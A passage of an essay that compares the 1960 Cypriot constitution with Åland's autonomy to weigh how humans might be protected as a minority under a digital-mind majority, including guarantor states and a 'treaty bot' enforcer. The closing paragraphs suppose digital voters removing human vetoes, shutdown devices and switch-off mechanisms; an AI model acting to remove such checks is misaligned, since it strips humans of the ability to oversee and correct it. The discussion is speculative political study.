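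Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands, belongs to Finland and has about 30,000 inhabitants, or half a percent of the country's population. From 1993 Finland paid the islands 0.45 percent of state revenue, not counting loans, and in 2021 it raised the share to 0.47 percent. The Finnish parliament can change the Act on the Autonomy of Åland only by the procedure for constitutional amendments and with two thirds of the votes in Åland's own parliament.

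| | Cyprus, 1960 | Åland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority's share of the population | About 18% | About 0.5% |
| What the minority could block | Every tax law, among others | Changes to its own autonomy law |
| If the two sides disagreed | Tax laws could lapse | The existing law continues |
| Outside guarantors | Greece, Turkey and Britain | The League of Nations, until 1946 |

Åland's veto is as strict as the Cypriot one but much narrower. Finland can raise taxes, pass budgets and reform its own pensions without Åland's consent. In Cyprus, the majority could do little with its taxes unless the minority agreed, so it had a constant reason to get rid of the rule.

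The majority also consented more fully in Finland than in Cyprus. Greece, Turkey and Britain settled the main terms for Cyprus in 1959, and many Greek Cypriots regarded those terms as imposed. Finland's parliament had passed its own autonomy law for Åland in 1920, before the League of Nations ruled on the islands. A rule that humans wrote for digital minds who could not yet vote would start out more like the Cypriot terms, unless digital minds had a real part in negotiating it.

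Outside guarantors did not save the Cypriot constitution. The Treaty of Guarantee allowed Greece, Turkey or Britain to act alone to restore it if joint action proved impossible, but Greece and Turkey each backed one community. In 1974 the military government in Athens supported a coup, Turkey invaded, and the island has been divided since. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the Åland Islands to Finland, although most islanders had wanted to join Sweden, and undertook to watch over the islanders' language and autonomy. The League dissolved in 1946, yet Finland renewed the autonomy law with Åland's consent in 1951 and 1991. Sweden remained a friendly neighbour with an interest in the islands, and Finland also had Swedish-speaking citizens on the mainland.

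If a digital government collected a fifth of wages in tax, a human pension costing 0.045 percent of wages would take 0.225 percent of its revenue, about half the share that Åland receives from Finland. But Ålanders pay Finnish taxes, so much of what they receive is their own money. They are also Finnish citizens who can move to the mainland and work there. Humans without wages would mostly receive money paid by others and could not join the payers.

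### A guarantor for humans

The nearest equivalent to Sweden would be another digital country with a reason to care about humans, perhaps one where most voters were uploads who still thought of themselves as human. It could make trade or defence agreements conditional on the payments. It would have to be strong enough to matter and stay friendly for much longer, in its own time, than Sweden has. If it wanted human land, it might become the kind of guarantor that Cyprus had.

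Humans could also try to build a guarantor for the constitution. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a "treaty bot", like the one Assadi discussed, could enforce a constitution as well as a treaty. The less capable side could design it and let the more capable side inspect it, to reduce the risk of a hidden flaw. Humans would be the less capable side, and might not be able to design an enforcer strong enough to restrain an electorate of 8 trillion. They would have the best chance early, while they could still check the work themselves.

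An enforcer also needs force, and Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any autonomous army or police, partly to prevent coups. If humans could veto the use of those forces, officials could not use them to collect human property against a court order. The digital majority would have the same reason to remove that veto as to remove devices that shut down its machines. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making many permanent choices early, and digital voters might reasonably refuse an enforcer that nobody could ever switch off. Humans would then have to accept an enforcer that a large enough majority could switch off.
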